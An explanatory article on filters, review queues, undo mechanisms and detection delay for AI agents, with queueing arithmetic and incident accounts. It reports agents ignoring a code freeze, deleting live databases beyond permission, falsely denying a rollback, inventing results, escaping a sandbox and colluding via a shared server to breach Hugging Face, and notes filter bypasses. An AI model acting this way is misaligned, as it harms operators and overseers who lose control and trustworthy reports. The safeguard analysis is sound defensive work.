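# Output filters and human review queues as safeguards for high-volume AI agents

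## How agents act, and where filters and reviewers check them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, not only by writing text. An action, or tool call, is a step in which the agent runs a command, changes data, sends a message or spends money. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, similarly distinguishes agents by their ability to act on decisions that their models make while running, which goes "beyond simple chatbots producing text outputs".

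Organisations that let agents work unattended often rely on two safeguards. An output filter automatically blocks, edits or flags what an agent has produced. A review queue holds agent decisions for a person to approve, reject or inspect. Both can fail even when the filter is accurate and the reviewers are competent, because the filter may run after the agent's action has taken effect, and the queue may receive more decisions than people can read.

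### One refund, step by step

Take an online shop whose agent handles refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses much the same example, with a tool, initiate_refund, that starts the repayment. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent then goes through a cycle:

1. It reads what it has so far: the message, the shop's refund rules, any earlier results.
2. It proposes an action. In practice the language model writes a short structured request with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, such as an order number.
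3. Ordinary software around the model executes the request.
4. The agent reads the result, and the cycle starts again.

On the first pass, the agent looks up the order and learns that the kettle cost €40. On the next, it proposes a refund of €40, and the payment system sends the money. On the last pass, it has nothing left to do, so it writes "Your refund is on its way." In OpenAI's software for building agents, a response without a tool call is one of the signals that end the run.

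To make a payment, the model writes a request and other software carries it out. A check meant to prevent a wrong payment has to run between those two steps. The customer sees only the closing sentence, which the agent writes after the payment has been made.

### Where a check can stand

A check before execution examines each proposed action, which runs only if it passes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach their own checks ("hooks") to fixed points in the agent's cycle, and a hook that runs before a tool call can block the call. Anthropic's example is a short script that searches each proposed command for "rm -rf", an instruction to delete a folder and everything in it, and blocks any command that contains it. A hook that runs after the call cannot block it because the tool has already run.

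A person can check the tool call at the same point as the script. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a run that records an interruption instead of executing the tool. The application collects a yes or no, and the run then resumes from its saved state, even if hours have passed. The €40 stays in the shop's account while the request waits.

After execution but before the customer sees an answer, a check can read the tool's result and the draft reply. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a working paper that proposes a control architecture for agents, states the limit of a check in this position: "Cannot prevent the just-completed action; can prevent the next." If a fault makes the agent pay the same customer repeatedly, such a check can stop it after the first payment. It can also keep a stray card number out of the reply. But a filter that reads only the final text may miss an error in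 the refund itself, because "Your refund is on its way" is polite and true whether the agent paid €40 or €4,000.

Besanson also describes a monitor that runs during the action and can interrupt it, for example when costs exceed a budget. Such a monitor suits long jobs better than a payment that completes in a second.

The last position is the log, which a person or a program reads after the session ends. The shop can use the log to find the €4,000 refund, ask for the money back and change the rule that allowed it, but it can no longer stop the payment.

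Vendors have begun to support checks at these extra positions. In Microsoft's Foundry platform, guardrails can scan a plain model's user input and final output. For an agent, they can also scan the tool call and the tool's response, though Microsoft still labels both additions a preview. An administrator who sets up a control only for the input and output leaves the tool calls unscanned. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for such checks, lists eight positions from start-up to shutdown. Its rationale is that classifiers on inputs and outputs often receive isolated text, with no information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has read so far. For example, an agent can safely post a meeting summary to a chat channel, but once it has opened a confidential file, the same tool with the same permissions can leak that file.

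OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that, by default, a check on the user's input runs in parallel with the agent to save time, so the agent may already have run tools when the check flags a problem. Developers can prevent this by switching to a blocking mode, which adds a delay. In OpenAI's software, input checks also run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. If a reception agent passes the kettle complaint to a refund agent, which passes it on to a third agent for the reply, neither kind of check covers the refund agent. OpenAI therefore advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect."

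A check can also fail in a way that lets the action through. If a Claude Code hook consults a web service and the service times out, Anthropic's software treats the timeout as a non-blocking error and the tool call goes ahead. The same happens if a hook script exits with code 1, the usual Unix failure code, because the code that blocks is 2. An administrator could believe for months that every deletion was being checked when the check had been crashing. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends the opposite default, where the action does not run if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

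### Why filtering was adequate for a chatbot

A chatbot has a shorter cycle than an agent. It reads a message, writes a reply and shows it. The reply has no effect until someone reads it, so the chatbot's operator can hold it back. Amazon's Bedrock service does this by default. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), the guardrail holds and scans each portion of the answer before sending it to the user. If the filter blocks a harmless portion by mistake, the user can rephrase the question.

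Filters could also act too late here. Microsoft offered approved customers an asynchronous filter that showed text immediately but delivered its warnings late, trading safety for speed. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes the same weakness in any filter that waits for the complete answer while the user sees it appear word by word. It proposes a guard that scores the text as it streams and can cut it off midway. At worst, a person reads something the provider wanted to withhold. That can be serious, but a provider could prevent it completely by accepting a short delay.

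Delaying a refund agent's final message cannot stop or reverse a refund, because the agent writes that message after its tools have run. Organisations already had filters when they adopted agents, and it is easy to see why they kept them. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, which offers its own guard model, such models check both the inputs and outputs of most chatbots and similar systems. Filters still work as before on the text that an agent writes.

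### How often a filter is wrong

Even if the shop moves its filter to the right place, before execution, the filter will still make two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops or flags. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Most filters compute a score and act when it exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), which concerns filters on streaming text, gives two examples. The operator of a children's service wants few misses and accepts false positives, while frequent false positives in a customer-service bot would annoy its users.

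Predicting how many of the filter's alarms will be real requires the base rate as well as these two rates. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful.

The numbers from here on are illustrative. A company's agents take 5,000 actions an hour, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. The filter misses 10% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones.

- Harmful actions: 5,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.5 an hour, or one every two hours.
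- True alarms: 90% of 0.5 = 0.45 an hour.
- False alarms: 1% of the 4,999.5 harmless actions = about 50 an hour.

The filter raises about 50.4 flags an hour, of which 0.45 are real, so there are about 111 false alarms for every true one. False alarms dominate mainly because harm is rare in this fleet, and wrongly flagging even a small percentage of the harmless actions produces far more flags than the harmful actions do. If 1 action in 100 were harmful, nearly half of the filter's alarms would be real at the same error rates.

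Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of the filter because almost every action is harmless. The filter judges 99% of actions correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.99% and catch no harmful actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against using overall accuracy for this reason. It recommends reporting the share of harmful actions caught at a stated false-positive rate, since the number of false positives determines whether people can still use the review queue.

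The filter misses 10 per cent of the 0.5 harmful actions per hour, so about one every 20 hours passes without a flag. Hiring more reviewers would not catch these, because reviewers see only flagged actions.

### The arithmetic of the review queue

The company sends about 50 flags an hour to human reviewers, who take three minutes to judge each one. That makes about 150 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy 2.5 reviewers full time. The queue's arrival rate is the number of cases that come in per hour (here 50.4), and its service rate is the number that one reviewer can finish per hour (here 20). Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the number of cases that all the reviewers together can finish per hour.

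With two reviewers, utilisation is 126%. They finish 40 cases an hour and fall behind by about 10. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates software teams made up of people and agents, keeps the running total with a simple rule:

backlog now = old backlog + new arrivals − cases resolved (and never below zero)

The two reviewers start an eight-hour shift with no open cases and end it with 84. A flag raised at that point waits about two hours for review. If the agent paused before acting, a customer with a cracked kettle waits two hours for €40. If it did not pause, a wrong payment will have been gone for two hours before anyone checks it. Waiting will not clear the backlog. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of human review of AI work, shows that the queue is stable only if the average demand for reviewers' time is strictly below the time they have. The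 model also counts the errors that reviewers miss, because many return to the same team as complaints and corrections and add to its load.

The two reviewers could keep up if they decided each case in about 2 minutes 20 seconds rather than three minutes. But each of them would see a real problem only once or twice a shift, and repeated requests of this sort wear down attention, a decline that researchers call approval fatigue.

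Hiring a third reviewer brings utilisation down to 84%. On paper that leaves slack, yet cases still wait, because flags do not arrive at even intervals. Five may come in one minute and none in the next ten. A reviewer with nothing to do in the quiet minutes cannot store that time for the busy ones, and once a cluster has formed, only spare capacity can clear it. Besanson applies the standard formula for this situation to the escalation of agent decisions (escalation means passing a decision from the agent or an automated check to a person):

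$$W_q = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

$W_q$ is the average wait before a reviewer picks up a case, $c$ is the number of reviewers, $\mu$ is the rate at which each reviewer handles cases, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which cases arrive. $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the probability that all reviewers are busy when a new case arrives. The denominator is the spare capacity, and as it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

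With three reviewers and 50.4 flags an hour, spare capacity is just under 10 cases an hour and the average wait is about 4.5 minutes. If volume rises by 10%, utilisation reaches 92%, spare capacity falls by half, and the wait grows to about 11.5 minutes. At 15% more volume, utilisation is 97% and the wait is about 28 minutes. At 20% more, arrivals exceed capacity and the backlog grows for as long as that volume lasts. A manager who tracks only utilisation would see a modest rise, from 84% to 97%, while the wait became six times as long. A fourth reviewer at the original volume would cut the wait to about 40 seconds, but the budget would be hard to defend because the team would be idle more than a third of the time.

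The formula assumes that flags arrive independently of one another and that review times vary at random around their average. Flags from a real fleet are probably less independent. A hundred agents that run the same model on the same instructions can all have trouble with the same unusual order form in the same minute, and bunched flags make waits longer than the formula predicts.

How long a case can wait for review depends on the action. Besanson argues that escalation comes too late if the wait lasts beyond the point where the action becomes harder to undo. In his worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system refuses it if no decision arrives. If the same limit applied to the three reviewers, about one case in seven would exceed it at the original volume, and about four in ten with 10% more volume. The company then has to decide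 whether to refuse or approve unanswered cases. Refusing them stalls the agents' legitimate work whenever the reviewers are busy, while approving them means the review stops working under load, when the company most needs it. Besanson insists on refusal, which is surely right for irreversible actions, but a shop that leaves thousands of customers without small refunds will feel pressure to relax the rule.

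### Reviewing everything, or ten times as much

One alternative to a fallible filter is to have people review every action. The table shows the consequences, using the same illustrative figures.

| Actions per hour | What people review | Cases per hour | Reviewers fully occupied | Backlog of two reviewers after eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Flags only | 50 | 2.5 | 84 |
| 5,000 | Every action | 5,000 | 250 | 39,680 |
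| 50,000 | Flags only | 504 | 25 | 3,716 |
| 50,000 | Every action | 50,000 | 2,500 | 399,680 |

Two people reviewing all 5,000 actions would have about 1.4 seconds for each, enough time to click but not to read. South expects ordinary users of agents to face a similar problem, with thousands of authorisation requests that they increasingly approve by reflex. Full review does have one real advantage, because it would put the filter's misses in front of a person, but reviewers working at that speed would not find them.

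Tenfold growth is the more likely cause of trouble, because a company can start more agents in an afternoon but needs longer to hire and train 23 reviewers. The filter's percentages stay the same, but reviewers have ten times as much work, and misses rise from one every 20 hours to one every two hours.

To let three reviewers keep up with the flags from 50,000 actions an hour, the company could demand a better filter. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would bring the flags back to about 54 an hour, if the miss rate stayed at 10%. But the miss rate may rise, because the simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the filter's threshold, which lets more harmful actions through.

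The other option is to choose which decisions reach a person. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats overseeing a fleet as a problem of allocating scarce attention, with explicit rules for when an agent must stop and ask. Some evidence suggests that escalating selectively works better than escalating more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2025 experiment in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more covert misbehaviour than blanket oversight at a false-positive rate of 1%, though in a test arena rather than a working company. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly finds, through modelling, that a system that escalates more can become less safe once reviewers tire. It did not include a trial with human reviewers, so the exact point at which more escalation starts to reduce safety is unknown.

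OpenAI's guide suggests selecting actions for review by their risk, which does not depend on spotting misbehaviour. Developers rate each tool on factors such as whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake, and a person reviews the riskiest actions, such as large refunds. If one action in 500 were a large refund, the fleet of 5,000 would produce 10 such cases an hour, which one reviewer could check in half an hour. The reviewer could read each case before the money moved, but would see none of the small refunds.

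## Deleted files and databases: what a later check cannot restore

A shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken €4,000 refund, but a company whose agent deletes its database has to find a copy, and the same deletion may have removed the copies. Two companies faced this problem after they let a coding agent, which writes software and runs commands, work where it could reach their live data. Both eventually recovered the data. A filter on the agent's replies would have come too late to prevent either deletion, though it might have helped with the recovery in the first case.

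### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, tested Replit's agent, which builds applications from instructions in plain language. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out any change to the live system.

In his post for day 9, quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that the deletion had happened the previous day, after he and the agent had spent hours improving the application's core pages. Tom's Hardware reports that he discovered the loss on day 9. The agent's first message about it, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, gave no hint of the cause. It said that the system had worked at Lemkin's last login, that the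 database now appeared empty, and that something must have happened in between. The agent later wrote that it had run the command "npm run db:push" without permission. Lemkin posted screenshots on 18 July.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many headlines repeated the word. A language model produces such an explanation afterwards, on request, so it is weak evidence of why the command ran. The command is more informative. "npm run" starts a script that a project's developers have saved under a short name, and a script called db:push usually updates a database's tables to match the code. A filter that searched for "rm -rf", like Anthropic's example hook, would have missed this command. Developers run such scripts routinely, so a filter that blocked every db:push would have caught it but also stopped a good deal of ordinary work. A check that enforced the freeze could have refused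 all changes without judging any of them. Without one, the agent could treat the freeze as one more instruction and ignore it.

A filter on the agent's replies would have had no text to check until the data was gone. It might then have flagged the words "database appears empty" and alerted a person sooner.

The agent's text mattered for the recovery because the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, and SaaStr confirms that the recovery succeeded despite the agent's false claim. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverts database changes. Even after the deletion, a reviewer could have corrected the agent's claim by checking it against that page.

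Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. His remedies were a refund for Lemkin, separate databases for development and live use, and better rollback (SFist, 2025). Separate databases limit what the agent can reach, and better rollback lets users undo more of what it does. Neither fix depends on a filter detecting a dangerous command.

### PocketOS, April 2026

An AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on a storage volume at Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to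 24 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the post in which Crane announced the recovery.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent is doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software. It meets a credential that does not match and sets out to fix this by deleting a volume. It finds an access key in an unrelated file and sends Railway one delete request. |
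| 9 seconds | The live database disappears, along with the backups on the same volume. |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive in public. |
| Saturday morning | Drivers arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of who they are. |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway cannot yet tell Crane whether recovery is possible. PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup, and he is rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. |
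| Monday 27 April | Crane posts that Railway has recovered the data. |

The request contained the word "volumeDelete", so a simple rule applied before execution could have stopped it. The rule would not have required insight into the agent's reasoning, but someone would have had to think of Railway's deletion command in advance. A filter on the agent's final reply would have run after the nine seconds. An alarm at that point would have gained Crane a few minutes at most, since he was writing to Railway within ten minutes anyway, and it would not have brought the recovery forward from Monday.

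Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It matches Crane's account of the request but differs about the key. In both accounts, a key that Crane had created to manage web domains could delete a company's database. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a key did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a key with too much access. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting to people who use agents.

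They also agree that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway already knew of this difference. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained it to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, the company extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and began delaying the deletion of backups too.

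Such incidents have continued with newer models. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups restored only part of it. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At an even pace, the agent would have deleted more than 4,000 files before a monitor that needed ten seconds to react could interrupt it.

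### What 290 reports have in common

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers more than the dramatic incidents that reach the news. It draws on 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, excluding duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report software problems, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their definitions, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

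The collection cannot be used to estimate how often agents destroy files, because people file reports when something has gone wrong. Among the incidents and attacks whose outcome was known, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

After causing harm, agents carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where their reaction was known. In 11% they gave a false account, such as invented test results or made-up recovery steps, and in only 21% did they acknowledge the harm. A filter that checked the agent's closing message would therefore have found no admission in about four cases out of five. Vanlightly describes how this can happen without any attempt to deceive. A user asked Google's Gemini agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on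 as though it had worked, and each "move" into the missing folder destroyed a file. The agent then listed the original folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the causes into three overlapping groups. The model contributed to 168 reports, typically by taking an action the user had not wanted. The surrounding software, which runs the model's commands and is supposed to restrain them, contributed to 218 reports. The user's review of requests contributed to 105.

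Many of the software failures came from filters that checked the text of a command but could not determine what it would do. If a user forbids the agent's built-in delete tool, the agent can run "rm" instead, and if the filter also blocks "rm", a line of Python can remove the same file. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks harmless but runs whatever the script contains. Forbidding more words does not solve this, and several of the products in the study already came with more than a hundred filter rules.

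User approval failed mostly because users had turned it off, allowing the agent to act without asking in 80 of the 105 reports. In 31, the approval request gave too little information for an informed answer, usually showing a command without indicating which files it would change. Even a careful reviewer, like the filter, cannot tell from such a command which files are at risk.

### Which losses are recoverable

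A snapshot, a saved copy of data from one moment, can completely reverse a deletion, except for changes made after the snapshot. A compensating action offsets the original action with a second one, without undoing it, as when a shop reclaims a wrong refund. For some actions, neither remedy is available. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a leaked credential, which nobody can "unread", and Vanlightly gives the example of an email that its recipient has already opened.

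| What the agent did | Best available remedy | What has to exist already | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted or overwrote a file | Restore a snapshot | A copy beyond the agent's reach | Work done since the snapshot |
| Refunded too much | Reclaim the difference | A customer who agrees, or a right to charge | Time and perhaps goodwill |
| Exposed a password | Replace the password | A way to cancel the old one | Anything a stranger read or copied with it |
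| Emailed a confidential file | Ask the recipient to delete it | Nothing that guarantees success | The secret |

Commands with the same name can belong in different rows. Deleting a volume through Railway's website was reversible for two days. Railway's documentation said the same deletion was permanent when made through the API, but the data turned out to be recoverable because Railway held other copies. All that Saturday, nobody at PocketOS knew whether the deletion could be reversed.

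In a study of agent use published in February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. The study drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some of these actions may be reversible, because the record of an interaction can show that an agent asked to delete a table, but often not whether the customer keeps a backup.

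At a rate of 0.8%, the company from the earlier example, whose agents take 5,000 actions an hour, would have 40 irreversible actions an hour, or 960 a day. Reviewing each one before execution, at three minutes apiece, would fully occupy two reviewers. With three, utilisation would be 67% and the average wait about 80 seconds, by the same queueing formula. Reviewing these 40 actions an hour is slightly less work than reviewing the 50 flags an hour from the company's filter, and it would cover every irreversible action, including the harmful ones that the filter misses.

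Something still has to pick out the 40. "volumeDelete" would be easy to classify, but "npm run db:push" would probably pass as routine. The percentage may also be quite wrong for a particular company. Software development accounted for nearly half of the tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, and programmers keep earlier versions of most of their work. An agent that mainly writes to customers takes an irreversible action with nearly every message, and most of those messages are what the company wants it to send.

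### Acting first and checking afterwards

If the other 99.2% of actions really are reversible, a company could let agents take them and check later. GoEx, a 2024 proposal for software that carries out agents' actions, argued for this approach because people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than by the code that will produce it. Under the proposal, an agent may act first if the software can undo the action or has limited the possible damage beforehand. The 290 reports support this somewhat, since users who approved a command often could not tell what it would do, whereas a list of deleted files is easy to understand.

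Snapshots are the simplest way to undo an agent's changes. Replit's rollback returned Lemkin's project, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. How much a snapshot saves depends on when the operator made it and how long the operator keeps it. Railway's *Backups* offers daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for 27 days and monthly copies kept for 89 days. If someone notices an error the next morning, restoring a daily copy loses at most about a day of work from before the error, plus any work done since. If an agent corrupts records and nobody notices for two months, only the monthly copies are old enough, and restoring one could discard nearly three months of good data along with the bad. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when the affected user noticed the harm, the user noticed late in 10% and never noticed in another 8%.

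Staging holds changes back until someone accepts them. On Railway's website, edits to a project collect in a list and take effect only when the user presses "deploy". Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that does the same for everything an agent does to the files on a computer. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs its commands in a view of the disk that looks real. YoloFS keeps a table of every path the agent has changed, with what the agent should find there: a new version, the original file under another name, or nothing.
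2. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS enters "nothing" in the table and leaves the real file alone. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS first copies it to a separate store, and the agent edits the copy.
3. After each command, YoloFS places a marker in a running log. The agent can inspect what that command changed and go back to the state before it.
4. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. The user can commit the changes to the real disk or discard them all. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

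Reading a secret is different because no log can reverse it, so YoloFS pauses the agent and asks the user when a command tries to open a file in a protected place. Suppose the agent builds a program with a malicious component that tries to copy the user's login key. A user who had approved only the build command would have had no warning. YoloFS names the key file in its question when the command tries to open it, so the user can refuse access to that file.

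Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked like part of the job, so the agents left them in staging for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. These results are encouraging, but 11 tasks are few, and the people who designed the system also designed the test. The final review still needs a person who reads the list of changes, and a tired reviewer may accept a change that looked right to the agent.

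YoloFS covers files on the user's machine. PocketOS's database was hosted by Railway, and the command to delete it went over the network, where a local filesystem could not block it. At best, YoloFS would have prompted Crane for approval before the agent opened the file containing the access key, and only if he had protected that file's location.

### How long a delay has to be

Railway's 48 hours are a form of delayed execution, in which the system accepts an instruction but carries out the irreversible part later. The delay is useful only if someone discovers the mistake and cancels it in time:

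$$T_{\text{notice}} + W_q + T_{\text{review}} \le D$$

$D$ is the delay, $T_{\text{notice}}$ the time until a check or a person flags the action, $W_q$ the wait in the review queue, and $T_{\text{review}}$ the time a reviewer needs to decide and cancel.

The two reviewers from the earlier example receive 50.4 flags an hour and can review 40. If agents and reviewers work around the clock, the backlog grows by 10.4 cases every hour. After $t$ hours it holds $10.4t$ cases, and a new flag waits $10.4t/40$, or $0.26t$, hours. If flagged actions run after a ten-minute delay, the first ones take effect unreviewed after about 40 minutes. With a 48-hour delay, this happens on the eighth day. From then on, every flagged deletion runs before anyone reviews it.

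With three reviewers, the average wait was about four and a half minutes, so a 48-hour delay leaves plenty of time for review. A delay can absorb a busy afternoon or a night without staff, but it cannot make up for a permanent shortage of reviewers. It also has to be long enough to cover days when reviewers are off. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database on a Friday afternoon. A 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before a team that works Monday to Friday returned to work.

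Crane would not have needed until Monday to notice the deletion, because a service fails when its database is gone. Under a "soft delete", such as the one Railway has since introduced for programs, the data goes out of use at once but the system erases it later, so somebody can undo the deletion when people complain. Under staging, nothing breaks while a change waits, so nobody is harmed, but nobody has a reason to look at it either. For deletions, the soft delete is probably the better default, provided that the company can tolerate a short outage. Withdrawing the data does not help with a payment or an email, so the system has to hold the action itself. Customers will accept that delay more readily for a large refund than for a reply to a simple question.

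### Where undo gives out

An agent that can delete data can often delete the means of restoring it, so a backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials do not give access to it. The backups Crane had counted on were on the same volume as the database, and Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Git, the standard tool for keeping earlier versions of code, has the same weakness. It stores its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can overwrite or delete that folder. Git also keeps no earlier versions of files the user has told it to leave out, which are often the sensitive ones.

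A provider's safeguards may also cover the deletion of a whole volume but not of the data inside it. In another Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had accidentally deleted the tables in a database and asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply called the two situations very different. PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume itself, and Railway keeps safeguards for that kind of infrastructure-level event. The customer's volume still existed, but the tables inside it were gone.

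Agents are unreliable sources on how to undo their own damage, as the false advice about Replit's rollback showed. When the Gemini user asked the agent to reverse its moves, it searched for files in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that people and systems outside the agent may have to handle recovery, because the error that caused the damage also distorts the attempt to fix it. Companies can prepare cheaply by testing a restore before they need one.

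Restoring data does not undo what other systems did with it in the meantime. Customers who had joined PocketOS in the previous three months were missing from the old backup, but Stripe, which handles its payments, still had them on file and kept billing them. Crane expected reconciling the records to take weeks. Railway recovered the data two days later, which presumably spared him much of that work, but by then the rental firms had spent a weekend taking bookings by hand, and the recovered database had none of those bookings.

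## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: agents identified a week later

Crane knew within ten minutes that an agent had deleted PocketOS's database, but OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During an OpenAI hacking test, the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the agents were its own.

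In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach. But the agents shared a server that supplied software packages, and some began leaving notes for one another on it. Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes.

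On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, and their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the notes as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, so OpenAI is the only source for what its monitoring detected and when.

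### Alerts that did not stop the tests

Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and its discovery by someone who can stop it. The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, more than eight days later. That alert was about an intrusion by test agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the Hugging Face breach.

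OpenAI had received earlier signals, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) faults the company for not acting on them. OpenAI's report describes these four:

| Date | Signal | Response | What a full stop could still have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Not recorded | The whole attack |
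| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | Staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop | The whole attack, two weeks away |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the shared server under heavy agent activity | Staff take the server offline, cancel the agents' credentials and rebuild it | The whole attack, six days away |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual account activity | Staff begin to stop the tests five and a half hours later | Further damage inside OpenAI, but nothing at Hugging Face |

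The monitoring worked on 27 June. Responders read the alert, traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff then advised that the test could continue. A faster alert or a larger team would not have changed that decision. OpenAI also writes that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board in early July.

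The response on 5 July was more forceful, but the tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again.

An attack was probably harder to recognise inside a hacking test than elsewhere. Network scanning, which would be alarming in an accounting department, resembles the assigned work in ExploitGym. Staff could easily attribute an alert to the test, even when the agents had gone beyond it.

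All three dated alerts fell on a weekend, as did most of the attack. OpenAI does not discuss whether staffing affected its response. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### What people could still contain

OpenAI had tools to monitor its network, accounts and server availability. It also had a system for monitoring chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, but had applied it mainly to its staff's coding agents and had given research tests less attention. OpenAI's timeline shows no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that covers the entire attack. On 9 July, its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but OpenAI does not record whether this alerted anyone.

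On 19 July, the agents kept working after the alert. Within two hours and 40 minutes, they had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. After almost four hours, they controlled a machine outside their sandbox. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI does not say when a person first read the alert, so it is impossible to tell how much of that time was spent waiting, investigating or deciding.

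An hour would have been soon enough to stop the agents before they read the secrets, but it would have been too long at Hugging Face. The agents there posted working credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first extracted internal data. After that, stopping the agent that had found the credentials would not have contained the leak.

Hugging Face ended the attack itself by cutting off access on Monday 13 July. The agents' last recorded action came about 46 hours after they first ran a command on its servers. Hugging Face's detection system uses a language model to separate significant security signals from routine ones, and SecurityBrief UK reports that combining those signals revealed the breach. OpenAI was expecting its agents to hack something, but Hugging Face had no reason to expect this activity on its servers.

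The delay also made a second intrusion easier. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found security keys that the earlier agents had left on the shared server and used them to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had discovered the first intrusion on 13 July, it would have had six days to remove those keys.

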